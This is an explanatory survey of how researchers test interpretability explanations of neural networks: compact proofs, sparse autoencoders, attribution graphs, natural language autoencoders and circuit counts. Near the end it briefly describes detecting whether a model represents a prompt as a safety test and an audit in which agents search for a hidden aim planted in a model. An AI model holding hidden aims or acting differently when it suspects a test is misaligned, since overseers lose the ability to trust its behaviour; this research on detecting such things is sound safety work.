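A lender can check its explanation of one decision by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. Explanations of what happens inside a network are harder to check. A researcher may find neurons that respond to wheels, or a dial-like representation of a number's last digit, and explain convincingly how the network uses them, even though most of the computation happens elsewhere. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much of the computation such an explanation covers, but a poor explanation can score well on most of them.

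### Shorter proofs from better explanations

One test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the network. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks started from different random weights and were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This proof requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input makes it more than 64 times as long.

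The networks use a simple mechanism. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number smaller by one, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. In the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest, so 50 has the highest score. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

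This knowledge lets a computer check far fewer cases. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. The simple sequences contain only the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and at most one other. To cover the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, the proof checks sequences made from 50, 3 and 12 and sequences made from 50, 3 and 49. Even shorter proofs use the fact that small numbers get little attention and replace all numbers well below the largest with a single worst case.

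Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind. These are the average results for five of them, with length measured by the number of arithmetic operations:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as one worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
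| The same, but combine worst cases carelessly | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also replace one part of the network with a crude approximation | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The third and fourth rows differ by one small step of reasoning. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the right answer if the largest number is even and 0 if it is odd, and another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it treats the same number as odd for one part and even for the other.

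In general, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation was more accurate. For example, some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and they worked best on the networks where this was closest to true. A researcher has to consider the proof's length and the strength of its guarantee together, because running every sequence gives the best possible guarantee without explaining anything.

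The main obstacle is noise in the weights. The attention rule comes from multiplying four tables of weights, and each table contains small irregularities that mostly cancel in the real network. Nobody knows a short reason why they cancel, so a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately, their limit on the total error was many times larger than the real error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why the noise stays small. A weak guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it is right but the proof can't show that the noise stays small.

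The method has since helped researchers identify incomplete explanations. In 2024, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two other groups had already published explanations of such networks, but neither led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights, which let them guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of their networks, about three times faster than running every input. Gross and others also extended the approach to the neurons in pizza networks for modular addition.

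*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, wherever it came from. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The program also needs an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most of what people ask language models to do. So far, the method has succeeded only on small networks with exactly defined tasks.

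### Rewriting activations as features

For large models, researchers usually rely on a weaker test, which measures how much of the network's activity their explanation can reproduce. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

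A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained on the activations of the model under study. It learns a dictionary of features, perhaps 16,000 or 131,000, each a direction in activation space. It approximates every activation as a weighted sum of only a few features, often 64. For example, if an activation is the pair (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can write the activation as 5 times that feature. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

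The usual score is again explained variance, this time for the activations. It can be very misleading when most of the variance lies along a single direction. If 999 of every 1,000 units of variance lie along one direction, an autoencoder that reproduces only that direction scores 99.9%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which the autoencoders reproduce almost perfectly. In all the other directions combined, which the paper calls the content, they leave 33% of the variance unexplained. Across the models tested, autoencoders with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the content unexplained.

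A bigger dictionary may not remove this remainder. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides it into a part that a weighted sum of the original activation can predict and a part that it can't. Its hypothesis is that the second part stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows. Training an autoencoder on text from one domain shrinks the remainder somewhat. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), such autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than GemmaScope, a public collection of general-purpose autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

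A good score also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial activations. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 known features. Three popular autoencoder designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth design, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test.

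### Training the autoencoder again

If a model had one true set of features and autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired the most similar features from two runs. Only 30% of the 131,000 features learned from Llama 3 8B had a close match in the other run, compared with 42% for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others.

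Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored highly on an automatic test. The nearest feature in the other run responded to single characters inside longer, often foreign, words. A researcher might reasonably have reported from the first run that the model has a feature for country names in court citations, but would not have found that feature in the second run.

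Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

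The higher figure is consistent with the lower ones, because Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement in smaller models and smaller dictionaries, and they used a stricter definition of a match. But agreement seems to be worse in larger models, which are the more interesting ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also explain part of the disagreement. The unstable features from different runs tend to fill the same region of the space of activations but divide it differently. Similarly, two surveyors can each describe every point in a field, one by its distance north and east of a post and the other by its distance northeast and northwest, without using any of the same directions. If this is what happens in the networks, the region is a property of the model, while the choice of features within it is partly an accident of training the autoencoder.

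A plausible name doesn't rule out such accidents. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features that seemed to have sensible meanings. People had also trusted heat maps that still looked plausible when the network's weights were randomized.

### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't explain how a model reaches an answer. To explain this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features in place of its neurons and drew attribution graphs, which are diagrams like the trace of 36 + 59.

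In another example, the model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, because the two-step explanation predicts that particular wrong answer. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skip the middle step, so the two-step explanation is true but incomplete.

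Such graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this figure is hard to measure precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as insight. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The published examples come from the successful quarter, so anyone who reads only those will overestimate how well the method works.

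The method has known limitations. The features don't fully reproduce the model's activations, and each graph represents the difference with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude itself, each explanation is a hypothesis until somebody changes Claude and gets the predicted result.

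### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes a language model's activations in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the assumption that the second copy can't reconstruct the activation unless the text contains much of the same information.

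Before this joint training, both copies were trained on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. At that stage, the rebuilt activations typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance. After the joint training, they explained 60% to 80%.

This procedure doesn't reward the text for being true or for being English, so the two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before rebuilding the activations. The scores fell only slightly, so the second copy seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

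That meaning is often partly false. In one example, the input was the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot, and the text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. In another, the input was about Korean historical records, and the text named a particular chronicle that the input didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

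The rebuilding score doesn't settle them either. Of three Claude models, Opus 4.6 had the lowest scores throughout training, yet its texts did best on four of five tests for information known to be in the activations. Ranking the models by this score alone would have been wrong for most purposes.

Changing the model's activations provides better evidence. In the couplet, the text describing the activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in that text and changed the other rhyming words to match. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. So the text described something the model uses, though not precisely enough to reliably control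 the ending.

Readers can catch a false claim about the input by looking at the input, but they have no such check for a claim about the model itself, such as that it represents a scenario as a safety test. The researchers checked these claims indirectly by rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. After the rewriting, the texts mentioned a test less often or equally often on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance. This supports using the method to compare sets of prompts, but not trusting a single sentence about a single activation.

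Unlike a simple dictionary, the copy that writes the text is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Even a true text describes only what the activation contains at one point in the computation. It doesn't give the rule that the network used to get there or describe what the network does next.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Better measurement might not be enough, because several incompatible explanations can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues counted such explanations in their networks for XOR. In one network, 85 circuits gave the right answer for every input. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 readings of which logical step each neuron performs, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The two candidate algorithms matched the neurons in 159 ways, all of which passed every test.

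The typical number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because fewer neurons were left over, but not to one. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since many are equally simple, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

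Conversely, one circuit can cover several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with puzzles in which the model reads which object is in which box and then fills in the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the puzzles, where 1 again stands for the whole model. The circuit for the puzzles did nearly as badly on addition. But a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the puzzles. It had combined connections from both, which could not be seen from its high scores.

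Mixtures may be common within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject of a task, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the other versions. Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 of 136 pairs of versions. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for puzzles about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those puzzles and 0.27 on puzzles about the eighth box. A researcher who reports "the circuit for finding what is in a box" may be averaging over several procedures.

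Some explanations are still better than others. XOR has too few inputs to be a demanding test, and better tests did distinguish the clock from the pizza. Two explanations that name different steps usually predict different results for some change to the network, and researchers can make that change to compare them. But the counts do show that passing the standard tests is weak evidence that an explanation is the only one, especially if nobody looked for another.

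### Explanatory optimism

All of this research assumes that there is something for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their conjecture about this the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and tools such as external memory.

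Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest arguing for the principle by analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds that can explain things are universal in a similar way, so that each can understand any other of the same class. They leave it to others to define the class.

The comparison is weak because one computer simulates another just by carrying out its steps. A person with enough paper and time could also carry out every multiplication in a language model, and would then have a complete description of the computation without being able to explain it. So even if people are universal in the way computers are, that doesn't imply they can understand a network. Understanding also requires rules short enough to grasp, and whether such rules exist depends on the network.

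The principle's wording also makes it hard to test. Testing the weak form requires a way to measure "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention explained variance as one possible measure. By that measure, people with an autoencoder could claim to understand 99.96% of the activity in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B while missing a third of its content. "Important" is no easier to define. If researchers count whatever they fail to understand as unimportant, no evidence could refute the principle.

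The best evidence that general rules can explain networks comes from small ones. Networks that do modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock) or pick the largest of four numbers follow rules that people can state, and these rules cover nearly everything the networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also stress that networks that do well on new inputs have captured some regularity, but it may come with an enormous list of exceptions. After studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their most consistent finding was massive complexity, and that apparently only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

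The theoretical limits on explanation apply to completely faithful explanations, so they count mainly against the strong form. The weak form could still be true. But no measurement of a large language model yet comes close to supporting even the weak form, and the noise in the networks that Gross and colleagues studied suggests that some of what remains unexplained may have no short explanation.

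### Useful partial answers

Many researchers have responded by setting more modest goals. Méloux and colleagues raise the option of settling for explanations that help people predict or control the model. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would judge methods by how much they help with practical problems with measurable results. Nanda had led the work that found the clock algorithm, probably the best-known success of the more ambitious approach.

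The precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while guaranteeing its behaviour requires a much more exact one. A maximally precise explanation would also record all the noise, which few people want.

Natural language autoencoders have already been useful in this limited way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts for its activations kept mentioning Russian well before the answer began, and often before anything in the question suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. The false details in the texts didn't matter because the researchers could confirm the cause in the data.

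An explanation method can fail in most attempts even when the goal is practical. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked an AI agent to discover it without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the new method succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

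A partial explanation can show that something is present in a network much more easily than it can show that something is absent. One faulty set of training examples was enough to explain the answers in Russian. But a researcher needs to know about the whole network, including the error nodes and the unexplained third, to establish that a model has no hidden aim or never relies on a certain feature. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, that would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the problem. A compact proof covers every input, but for now this is possible only for networks about as simple as the ones that find the largest of four numbers.
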